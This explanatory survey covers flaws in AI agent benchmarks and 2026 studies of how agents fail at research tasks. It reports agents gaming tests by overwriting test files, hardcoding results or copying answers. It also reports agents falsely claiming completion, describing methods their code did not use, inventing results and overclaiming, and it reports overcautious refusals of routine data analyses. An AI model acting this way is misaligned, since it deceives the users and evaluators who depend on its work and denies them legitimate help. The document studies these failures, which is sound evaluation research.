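Faulty tasks can also give credit for work an agent never did, as CORE-Bench did when the answers were already in its files. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, using a checklist built on two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass a run only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten violated the task requirement, and seven violated the grading requirement.

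One of them was τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks only that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, slightly more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files with tests that always pass.

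Zhu and colleagues showed that agents could exploit these flaws, but not that the agents on leaderboards had done so. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project, recorded what agents actually did in 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 1,634 of the logs and checked a sample of its findings by hand. The logs came from CORE-Bench, SciCode (programming scientific algorithms) and AssistantBench (finding information on the web). On CORE-Bench and SciCode, several agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. On AssistantBench, some agents raised their scores by guessing from common patterns instead of searching.

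Failures also need checking. According to the logs, the agent encountered at least one obstacle outside its control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. It might have failed even without the obstacle, since it may already have been on the wrong track.

### Leaked answers

Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had located the reference answer online, either in a public copy of the benchmark or in a paper. Scaffolds can also leak test material. One supplied with τ-bench included worked examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results.

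Leaks through training data, usually called contamination, are harder to find because the agent does nothing unusual during the run, and blocking web access does not prevent them. According to a TinyFish newsletter, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because every frontier model showed signs of contamination. It switched to SWE-bench Pro, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9%, compared with 80.9% on Verified. The newer tasks are also harder, so the 35-point difference is not a measure of contamination.

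If all models have seen the same answers, contamination raises every score and moves the best models closer to the maximum, where they are harder to tell apart. It can also change their ranking if one model has memorised more than another, but outsiders cannot check whether this has happened without the training data.

### Graders that miss or misread runs

In one PHYBench problem, the tension in a rope is √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball. Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal. The grading program, which compares the structure of two formulas, gave this answer no credit. A model grader can recognise equivalent formulas more easily, but it can also get simple arithmetic wrong. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the 2025 audit, reports that a model grader in WebArena, a test of web browsing, made mistakes on problems as simple as whether 45 + 8 equals 63.

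A run can also be scored as a failure without being graded. HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the general scaffold scored 30%, about 13 points behind the other. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced this gap to the way conversations end. The grader runs only after the simulated customer closes the conversation or the agent uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a failure. HAL graded 98% of runs in the specialised scaffold but only 51% in the general one.

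Liu then applied the benchmark's own grading rule to the saved runs. The general scaffold's score rose to 43%, tying the specialised one. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, which the rule passes whenever the database is unchanged, even if the agent did nothing. But the score also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require changing the database, and in all 23 of those newly passed runs the agent had made the required change.

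The correction helps the general scaffold less when each model is considered separately. The scaffold still trails for seven of the nine models, down from eight, although most of the gaps are now only a few points. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that general scaffolds sacrifice accuracy. The τ-bench results no longer support this, but similar results on CORE-Bench and a short version of SWE-bench Verified do not depend on this grader.

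A grader can also misread a file. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a command that regrades saved runs under new grading code. Some of its phone-service tasks have no simulated customer, and the command identifies these runs by the agent's name. Four files contained a slightly different name. For these, the command rebuilt the task without the customer's tools, so every recorded use of those tools failed and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The command printed warnings about individual steps but reported the new scores without an error.

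Even a correct change to a grader can affect the ranking. An announced fix to τ²-bench's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Liu found two more faults in HAL's records. First, the software that adds up costs counted some model calls twice. Reported token use was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, so the error changes comparisons between agents as well as the totals. HAL also hosts the CORE-Bench leaderboard, so the costs quoted earlier for Opus 4.1 ($412) and Opus 4.5 ($87) may each be up to twice the true figure. Second, HAL saved the grader's actions as the agent's in 68% of its 2,334 τ-bench airline records, which affects anyone who studies the logs. The grader carries out the reference actions itself to find the correct final state of the database.

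HAL's maintainers confirmed all three faults within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but they have not changed the published numbers. Liu recommends that leaderboards state what share of runs reached the grader. A label such as "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have exposed the scaffold error immediately. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that reported how many runs had failed.

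### What a pass/fail score leaves out

Pass/fail scoring discards information even when the grader makes no mistakes. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, compares the time with a limit, and then discards the measurement. A query that finishes just under the limit gets the same score as one that runs ten times faster. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that such scoring causes much of the saturation that people blame on easy tasks.

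SWE-bench Verified cannot rank its leading agents, partly because a pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information. Errors in its tests are also larger than the gaps between adjacent agents in the current top ten, which are at most 1.4 points. Stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents.

Correcting these errors helps identify the leading agents but not rank them. The number of agents statistically tied with the leader fell from 23 of the top 30 to 5, but no two agents adjacent in the ranking became distinguishable. The correction swapped 8 of 18 adjacent pairs, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random.

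The other problem is that pass/fail scoring gives a run no extra credit for exceeding the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with no perfect solution, in which each entry gets a contest score. When Dong and colleagues counted a run as a pass if it matched or beat the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten were statistically tied. Nearly half of all runs beat the median contestant, some by a wide margin. The official contest scores divide the same ten models into three distinct groups.

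Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separates newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then score zero on every contest, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart.

### A score with room above the reference

Dong and colleagues propose a score that keeps rising after an agent beats the reference. In the formula below, J is the measured quantity, such as a runtime. J_base is its value for a simple baseline and J_ref its value for a strong reference solution. G is 1 if the output passes a correctness check and 0 if it doesn't:

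s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

Suppose an agent must speed up a simulation that takes 80 minutes, and an expert's version takes 20. An agent that gets it down to 5 minutes has made it 16 times faster, compared with 4 times for the expert, so its score is log 16 / log 4 = 2. The table compares this with a pass/fail score and with a capped score, which gives partial credit up to the expert's level and no extra credit beyond it. All the programs produce correct output.

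| New runtime | Speedup | Pass/fail | Capped score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 0.8× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 minutes | 2× | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 minutes | 4× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 16× | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 75 seconds | 64× | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 seconds | 240× | 1 | 1 | 3 (3.95 before clipping) |

Because the score is logarithmic, equal ratios earn equal credit. Each doubling of speed adds 0.5 in this example, and the score is the same whether time is measured in minutes or seconds. A linear score based on the speedup would give the 5-minute program 5 points and the 75-second program 21, and a few such results could decide a whole ranking. Clipping at 3 further limits the influence of any one task. This matters most when the reference barely beats the baseline, because the denominator is close to zero. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of speeding up real software, one task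 where the expert achieved a speedup of only 1.001 would make up a third of the total score without clipping.

### What rescoring eight benchmarks showed

Dong and colleagues analysed published runs from eight benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified (a test of operating a computer), they looked only at how well pass/fail scores separate agents. No two adjacent agents in any of the three top tens differed significantly. The other five benchmarks had published a measured result for each run, so the researchers could rescore the runs. The table shows how many statistically distinct groups each score produces among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

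| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Capped | Credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 48% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 71% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 11% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks (mostly software) | 4% | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not available |

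ALE-Bench supports the case for graded credit well, because its top ten models are indistinguishable under pass/fail scoring but separate again when runs earn credit for results above the reference. The gain on AlgoTune is small. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already separated the leaders, and graded scoring did slightly worse because a few extreme results added noise. Few runs on METR's tasks beat the reference, so credit above it could not add much. SWE-fficiency's official score is already continuous but separates no models, because its method of averaging tasks lets failures dominate. The evidence therefore supports graded credit where many runs beat the reference and pass/fail scores no longer separate the leaders, which in this sample is mainly true of ALE-Bench.

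A small experiment on Terminal-Bench gave a similarly mixed result. Dong and colleagues ran four models three times on each of 13 tasks that produce a measurable result. Pass rates did not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, all of their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for the other two. Across all 13 tasks, however, the measured results separated only one pair of these three models, Opus 5 and Gemini, and that difference disappeared when the analysis included only passing runs. Two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex that had passed by cheating the test also stood out in the measurements.

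### Where graded credit doesn't work

The formula needs a quantity for which higher, or lower, is always better. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. They found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, although samples this small could miss them even if 10% to 15% of a benchmark's tasks had one.

Many scientific questions have one right answer, and no agent can do better than giving it. This is true of the questions about the rope in PHYBench, the switched-off gene in BioMysteryBench and the disease risk in GeneBench-Pro. Graders can give partial credit for a close number, but a wrong method can produce one by accident. To separate models better on these questions, benchmark designers can add tasks, run each task more times and correct errors in the reference answers.

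Larger research tasks, such as those in PaperBenchX and BixBench3, allow partial credit for each step or file, but only up to the level of the published paper. In the mouse example, an agent with a more accurate gene list than the paper's 412 would lose credit for every difference. This limit matters less while the best agents reproduce only about half of a study. SWE-fficiency and PaperBenchX both suggest that credit below the reference can be more useful than credit above it. In SWE-fficiency, the capped score distinguished the most groups, and in PaperBenchX, average scores are more informative than counts of full reproductions.

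Some research does produce a suitable quantity, such as prediction error on new data or the running time of a simulation. A benchmark can then reward agents for beating the published result, if it also checks how they did it. Without that check, an agent could get the highest possible score by copying the test data, which would reduce its prediction error to zero.

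## How agents fail at research

Even a correct pass/fail record doesn't show where a run went wrong, so researchers compare an agent's final report with its logs, code and data. Several studies did this in 2026, with broadly similar findings. Agents now manage most of the programming that research requires, but they often choose tests that cannot answer the question and keep conclusions that their own results undermine.

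### Two unpublished papers as a test

The most detailed evidence comes from a July 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the research questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it. Other tests of automated research either ask agents to improve a numerical score, which excludes open-ended work, or send AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. A developer can submit many such papers and publicise only the successes. The graders in a shadow evaluation, unlike conference reviewers, have spent months on the question.

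Both papers were submissions to the NeurIPS conference. One is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by editing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other is about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with $3,000 of model credit, rented graphics processors and full web access. It could also start subagents, separate agents that do part of the work or review a draft.

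The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject), but they liked the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents also handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. They needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it could not fix.

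Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five weaknesses. One was that the agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated the results as conclusive. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none useful and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

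The agents also responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking their experiments. A subagent that saw only the finished paper reviewed the drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. When an approach failed, the agents did not go back and start again. The alarm agent dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never changed direction and wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible.

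The agents used time and money badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. It spent just over a third of its model credit, and the alarm agent spent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The last weakness was instruction drift, in which the agents acknowledged rules early and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

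### The repeat with another model, and the limits of the study

To check whether OpenClaw was the cause, the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent also ran tests that were too small, and it contributed nothing new. It found a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on simulated changes. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

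In this repeat, the scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not have finished with most of its budget unspent. Its overspending therefore does not show that it lacks Opus 4.8's habit of stopping early. In both runs, the agent's plan was a poor match for its resources.

The graders may have been biased against AI-written work and unfamiliar approaches. This could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but it cannot explain the page counts, the unspent money or the choice of artificial data. The AI reviewers made similar criticisms, which adds some support, but nobody gave these reviewers a good paper, so they might have rejected anything.

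The lack of a human comparison is a larger gap. The original authors worked on their papers for much longer than six days, and nobody knows how well a researcher would have done in that time. The task also required a paper and didn't let the agents report that the question was still open, which may have pushed the alarm agent toward its sweeping negative claim. The names of the failures are partly interpretation, since the study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had committed too early to one idea.

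The study is therefore good evidence that these agents could not produce a conference-level paper on these two questions. Its sample is too small to estimate reliably how often each failure occurs.

### Three wider studies and their labels

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 questions from published papers in seven fields. The agent learns what earlier research had established and left unresolved, but not the paper's method or result. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every question once. Experts read a sample of the 800 runs, naming each kind of failure until they found no new ones, and identified 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to each run's code, logs and data then assigned 12,712 labels across all the runs, about 16 per run.

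The table gives some of the most common patterns, arranged in the order of a research project.

| Stage | Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Question and method | Measures something other than what the task asks for | 68% |
| Question and method | Runs an experiment that does not test the hypothesis | 53% |
| Carrying out the work | Writes code that differs from the stated method | 72% |
| Carrying out the work | Validates a result in a way that could not fail, or by a shortcut | 69% |
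| Reading the results | Draws a conclusion that the method does not support | 78% |
| Reading the results | Finds a serious flaw but keeps the conclusion | 83% |
| Reporting | Overclaims and plays down negative results | 78% |
| Reporting | Leaves out critical limitations | 62% |

In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that 30 published studies of language models had already answered, and compared the agents' conclusions with the published ones, claim by claim. A language model traced each wrong or missing claim to a stage of the project, such as planning or programming, and the researchers reviewed its labels. Most errors arose in planning and in drawing conclusions.

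*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) relies less on interpretation, because it uses real datasets from the life sciences with known faults planted in some of them. The benchmark has 79 tasks on checking data, 102 on analysing it and 22 on forming hypotheses from it. Averaged over eight models, agents got perfect scores in 61% of attempts at the data-checking tasks, 34% at the analysis tasks and 0.6% at the hypothesis tasks.

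These studies differ in how well they checked their labels:

| Study | Who assigned the labels or scores | How the researchers checked them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchEval | An AI judge | Compared them with experts' labels on 50 runs | No accuracy figures for single patterns |
| FIRE-Bench | A language model | Reviewed every label themselves | Counts any departure from the original method as an error |
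| DISCERN | Programs for data and analysis, a model for hypotheses | Had a second model check the programs and settled disagreements, and reviewed the hypothesis answers themselves | Few undamaged datasets |

The labels from AutoResearchEval's judge matched the experts' fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 on single patterns (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The experts reached 0.85 among themselves after five rounds of refining the definitions. The judge missed about a fifth of the failures the experts had marked, and about 15% of its labels did not match theirs. Fei and colleagues refined the definitions and tested the judge on the same 50 runs, so its agreement with experts may be lower on new runs.

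They are also less confident about patterns that require judging the agent's reasoning. These include the most common one, in which the agent finds a flaw but keeps its conclusion, so the 83% figure could be quite inaccurate.

### Choosing the question and the method

The most damaging mistake at this stage is an experiment that cannot isolate the effect being studied. In one FIRE-Bench task, agents must test whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of some racial groups. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, added back one racial label at a time, and compared the predictions. According to Wang and colleagues, all the agents skipped the removal, so other clues to race stayed in the notes. Two of the four agents scored zero in every run, and the best averaged 34 out of 100.

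That account does not quite fit every run. In a report reproduced in the paper's appendix, an agent working on this task says it removed the racial cues from 100 patients' notes and tested five labels on each. It found no significant difference between groups, although only 182 of the 500 predictions were usable. Either this agent used the control that Wang and colleagues say was missing, or it reported a step that its code did not carry out.

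FIRE-Bench also labels any departure from the original method as a deviation, even if the new method is sound. This probably inflates the count of planning errors. To see how much, Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' wrong claims and found that only 5% to 11% were plausible alternative answers. Between 76% and 95% contradicted the published finding or did not address the question.

In AutoResearchEval, agents often replaced the measure the task called for with one easier to satisfy, or stated a hypothesis that no realistic result could disprove. Their literature searches were thin in 55% of runs. These habits resemble the early narrowing that Kirgis and colleagues saw, in which agents proposed less interesting hypotheses each time one failed.

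Agents also differ in how often they propose a hypothesis. In DISCERN cases where the evidence conflicted with what the model expected, Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis 92% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra declined every time. Declining is reasonable when the evidence is weak, and GPT-6 Astra often gave a good reason, but a model that always declines has not shown that it can tell weak evidence from strong. Of the 94 hypotheses the eight models proposed, 47% got no credit for novelty, for example because they only restated the result.

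### Carrying out the work

Broken code and crashes are now a small part of the problem. They account for 8% of the labels in AutoResearchEval, and the most common pattern of this kind ranks 26th of 45. But their share depends on the task. On five FIRE-Bench tasks that required heavier computing, GPT-5 in an open-source scaffold ran out of time on three, and programming errors became more common than planning errors. Practical tasks were also the worst category for the best agent in *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 82 tasks that people find easy and agents find hard. The agent passed 8 of the 14 practical tasks, compared with 68% of tasks overall.

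More often, the code runs but the agent works on the wrong problem. In one AutoResearchEval task, the agent's score was its average result on six sub-problems. Five results were between −2.4 and 0.9, and the sixth was −12.1. The agent correctly identified the sixth as the main problem in its log. After one failed attempt to improve it, the agent turned to a sub-problem on which it already beat the reference and raised that result from 0.38 to 0.79, which added 0.07 to the average. Improving the sixth result by just a tenth, from −12.1 to −10.9, would have added 0.2.

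Agents also take shortcuts. In another task, the agent had to learn from example data how to solve differential equations. The README file stated the exact solution to one of them, sin(πx), and the agent submitted that formula without using the data. The formula's error was close to zero. On a task about quantum error correction, the agent wrote a real search program but set it to print a stored answer unless someone turned on an option, which the grader never did.

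Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating and found no significant cases, probably because their tasks gave agents no score to maximise except a reviewer's verdict. Their agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In AutoResearchEval, both shortcuts occurred in the 30 tasks with a target number. But even on the other 70 tasks, which had no target number, the judge found agents validating results in ways that could not fail, such as testing a method on data built to fit it.

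### Reading the results

The best-documented failure in these studies is that agents find a problem and then ignore it. In one AutoResearchEval run, the agent had to predict how much heating and cooling buildings would need. Its simple model had an error 22.4% lower than a neural network's, but the neural network had hardly learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% is typical. In its self-review, the agent called the neural network "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable", yet it left the 22.4% figure in the opening of the abstract. Retraining the network, or comparing the simple model with a one-line forecast that repeats the last value, would have fixed the paper.

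DISCERN measured the same behaviour with planted faults. Agents got full credit for spotting the fault in 425 analysis attempts, but in 126 of these (30%) they got only half credit for reflecting it in their conclusions. This rate was lowest for Claude Opus 5 (19%) and highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro (38%).

The 30% in DISCERN and the 83% in AutoResearchEval are compatible because they measure different things. A DISCERN task is a single analysis with a known fault, so its figure is the better guide to how often agents mishandle a given problem. An AutoResearchEval run is a whole project with many chances to leave a flaw uncorrected, and one uncorrected flaw is enough for the run to count toward the 83%. That figure suggests that agents will usually mishandle at least one problem over a whole project.

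Agents can also report problems that don't exist. DISCERN includes eight undamaged datasets, and across all eight models, agents correctly accepted them in only 19 of 64 attempts. GPT-6 Astra accepted one of the eight and Claude Opus 5 accepted five, but by the test used earlier to compare models, that difference is too small to separate them. The overall rate is low enough to matter in a laboratory, where rejecting good data wastes the work of collecting it. An agent that objected to everything would score well on a benchmark made only of damaged datasets.

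The remaining errors are simpler. In one FIRE-Bench task, agents test how well language models use information at different points in a long text. Accuracy is high when the information is at the start, falls when it is in the middle, and rises again when it is at the end. One agent ran the right experiment but overlooked the rise at the end and reported a steady decline.

### Reporting

An agent's report can misstate what was done or what it means, or, more basically, describe work that never took place. In 72% of AutoResearchEval runs, the code did something different from the method in the report, and in 61% the report contained a claim that no part of the run supported. Fei and colleagues point out that the agent had evidence against most of these claims in its own files but never checked the claims against it. A grader who reads only the report would miss these errors.

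Kirgis and colleagues describe more honest agents, which reported negative results openly and supplied a single program to reproduce every number. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. Those instructions may explain part of the difference from AutoResearchEval. AutoResearchEval's labels may also explain some of it, because they can count a limitation as concealed when the agent mentions it in one section but leaves it out of the headline.

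Honest reports can still be hard to use. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". The paper had gone through so many rounds of added caveats that a reader could not easily tell what the agent had found. It had no figures in its main text, while the original authors' paper had 15, and it cited 16 works, compared with their 52.

### False reports of completion

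When an agent says it has finished a task, a busy user may believe it without opening the files. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 97 tasks, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent must use 18 microscope images to measure how fast cells close a gap, then deliver a program, two tables, two charts and a report. A run passes only if everything it delivers meets every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did best, each passing 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%).

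Ten of the models ran in the same scaffold, Claude Code, which made their closing messages comparable. Of 849 failed runs, 641 (75.5%) ended with a claim that the task was complete, as did 90.1% of the 121 runs that passed.

An agent's claim that it had completed the task was almost no help in predicting whether the run had passed. Agents claimed completion in about 750 of the 970 runs, but only 109 of those (15%) passed, compared with 12% of all runs. The absence of a claim was slightly more informative, since only 12 of the 220 runs without one passed.

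As on CORE-Bench, error messages were no better a sign that a run would fail. At least one command failed in 94% of successful runs and 81% of unsuccessful ones.

Not all of the 641 messages were seriously misleading. Su and colleagues identified completion claims by their wording, so a message that said "done" and then listed what was missing might count as one. A run also needed 99.9 points out of 100 to pass, and many failed runs were nearly complete. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.9 points. The agents could not see the scoring rubric, so some may have reported completion because they had finished everything they had identified as required. The clearest cases of misleading messages are in the runs that scored below 50 points, 61% of which still claimed completion.

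Some runs may also have failed because of faulty grading. On the six electrochemistry tasks, one model averaged 94.9 points, yet no model passed any of them. An easily overlooked requirement could explain this, but so could a faulty rubric or an overly strict grader. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two leading models, graded the parts that needed judgment three times each, and a run had to get nearly full marks every time to pass. This grader found shortcomings in 97% of failed runs in materials science, where no model passed more than 9% of the tasks, but in only 43% of failed runs in quantum chemistry, where the best model passed 60%. Reading the runs that narrowly failed would show how many deserved to pass.

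The benchmark comes from Apodex, which also builds one of the tested models. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports a 12.4% pass rate for that model in the company's own scaffold, well behind the leaders, so there is no obvious sign that the tasks favour it.

### What newer models have and have not fixed

DISCERN tested OpenAI models released over about a year and a half. Between GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, scores out of 100 rose from 36 to 86 on checking data, from 36 to 77 on analysis and from 51 to 73 on hypotheses. GPT-4.1 did worse partly because it ran no code in 20 of the 181 data and analysis tasks.

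Invented results have probably become rarer too. In AutoResearchEval, the judge found them in 3 of 100 runs each by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7 Max. This is only indirect evidence of progress, because it compares models from different companies rather than successive versions of one model. Claims with no support in the agent's own files were about equally common in all eight systems. Even Opus 4.8, which received the fewest failure labels overall, averaged 14 such claims per run, against 18 for the worst model.

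Fei and colleagues conclude that the persistent failures come from the models rather than the scaffolds, but their design can't establish this because each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight ran in Claude Code. All eight systems also followed the same procedure, in which the agent reviewed its own report and nothing forced it to act on the review. Fei and colleagues leave open whether a scaffold that rejected unrevised reports would help.

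Newer models still sometimes identify a problem and then fail to act on it. Huang and colleagues found this least often in Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models they tested, but it still happened in about a fifth of the analyses where that model had diagnosed the problem correctly. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix the related weaknesses in open-ended work. When Kirgis and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode, the literature review and writing were much worse, but the main failures were the same.

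Newer models may also have become too cautious. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on DISCERN, yet it rejected seven of the eight sound datasets. Claude Fable 5 refused 73 of the 181 data and analysis tasks and 20 of the 22 hypothesis tasks. The refused tasks were routine analyses of public data, including four that all eight other models solved perfectly. Huang and colleagues did not establish why it refused. They have applied to an Anthropic programme that gives verified life-science organisations access under different safeguards, and plan to repeat the test with that access.

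The evidence on planning and backtracking is older. Most FIRE-Bench runs date from August 2025 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may have learned to design the missing controls. The most recent models tested in a shadow evaluation are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers, although Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research.

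## Reliability across repeated runs

Two agents with the same pass rate can be very different to work with. Users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves if an agent fails on the same ones every time, but they have to check everything if it fails at random. Reliability means how consistently an agent succeeds when someone repeats a task or changes it slightly, and how accurately it detects its own failures.

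### At least one success, or success every time

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of passing a task on every run, and its runs are independent. Two formulas give the chance that at least one of k runs passes (pass@k) and the chance that all k runs pass (pass^k):

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark's overall figure is the average of these values over its tasks. The table compares two agents that both average 50%. The steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks, while the erratic agent solves each task in half of its runs.

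| Agent | One run | At least one success in three runs | Three successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Cubing the average pass rate gives 12.5% for both agents, which is wrong for the steady one. Testers therefore have to run each task several times and record each task's results separately. If an agent passes four of five runs on a task, only four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain no failure, so the best estimate of its pass^3 on that task is 40%.

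When a team can recognise a good result, the chance that at least one run succeeds matters more than the success rate per run. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent had to improve a scientific machine-learning model. The largest gain required a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in two of four runs. A team that can measure the improvement needs only one such run. If each run independently has a 50% chance of finding the change, at least one of four runs will find it 94% of the time.

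In other research tasks, nobody can tell which run gave the best result. For *BIABench*, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 16 tasks from published microscopy studies, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria. They combined GPT-5.6 Sol with six scaffolds, ran each of these agents three times per task, and scored the output from 0 to 1 against the published result. In 40% of the agent–task pairs, the score varied by more than 0.2 between identical runs. Differences between runs accounted for six times as much of the variance in scores as the choice of agent.

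Five of the six agents scored within 0.04 of each other on their best of three runs, but their worst runs differed by 0.18. Pan and colleagues conclude that the agents differ mainly in reliability, not in what they can do at their best. The scoring may exaggerate this, because good runs cluster near the maximum score. A biologist without the published answer couldn't pick out the best run. The longest run was the best in only 20 of the 70 cases where the three runs disagreed, no better than a random choice. An expert's ratings of the methods in 20 runs had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the results.

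### How errors add up over a long task

The more steps an analysis has, the more likely an agent is to make an error in at least one of them. If an agent gets each of 14 steps right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 14 right about 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). To finish 90% of such analyses without an error, it would need to get each step right about 99.25% of the time.

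Real steps are not independent, and the formula is too pessimistic because agents can notice and repair their errors. An agent that fixes half of its mistakes would complete 70% of these analyses correctly, and one that fixes four in five would complete 87%. *BioAgent Bench* reports that frontier agents recovered from many routine software errors, while some weaker agents repeated the same failed correction or gave up. On CORE-Bench, too, failed commands did not predict a failed run.

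One early mistake can also make every step that depends on it wrong. If the first error ruins every later step, the average share of correct steps falls from 95% to 70%, while the chance of a perfect run stays at 49%. In a *BioAgent Bench* task on comparing genomes, the agent loaded every file whose name had a certain ending and so included an organism that did not belong in the analysis. Every later comparison then used the wrong set of organisms.

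Agents probably repair errors that stop a program, such as a missing software package, far more often than errors that let it keep running without a message, such as an extra genome. Scores on BixBench3 did not fall steadily with depth, which also suggests that a simple build-up of errors is a poor model of real analyses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of errors over long tasks as an open research question.

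### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have measured reliability for decades. They divided reliability into four dimensions and tested 15 models released over two years.

| Dimension | How the team measured it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: similar outcomes, steps and costs each time | Ran each task five times | Little |
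| Robustness: success under changed conditions | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | Modest gains with reworded instructions; most models already coped with the other changes |
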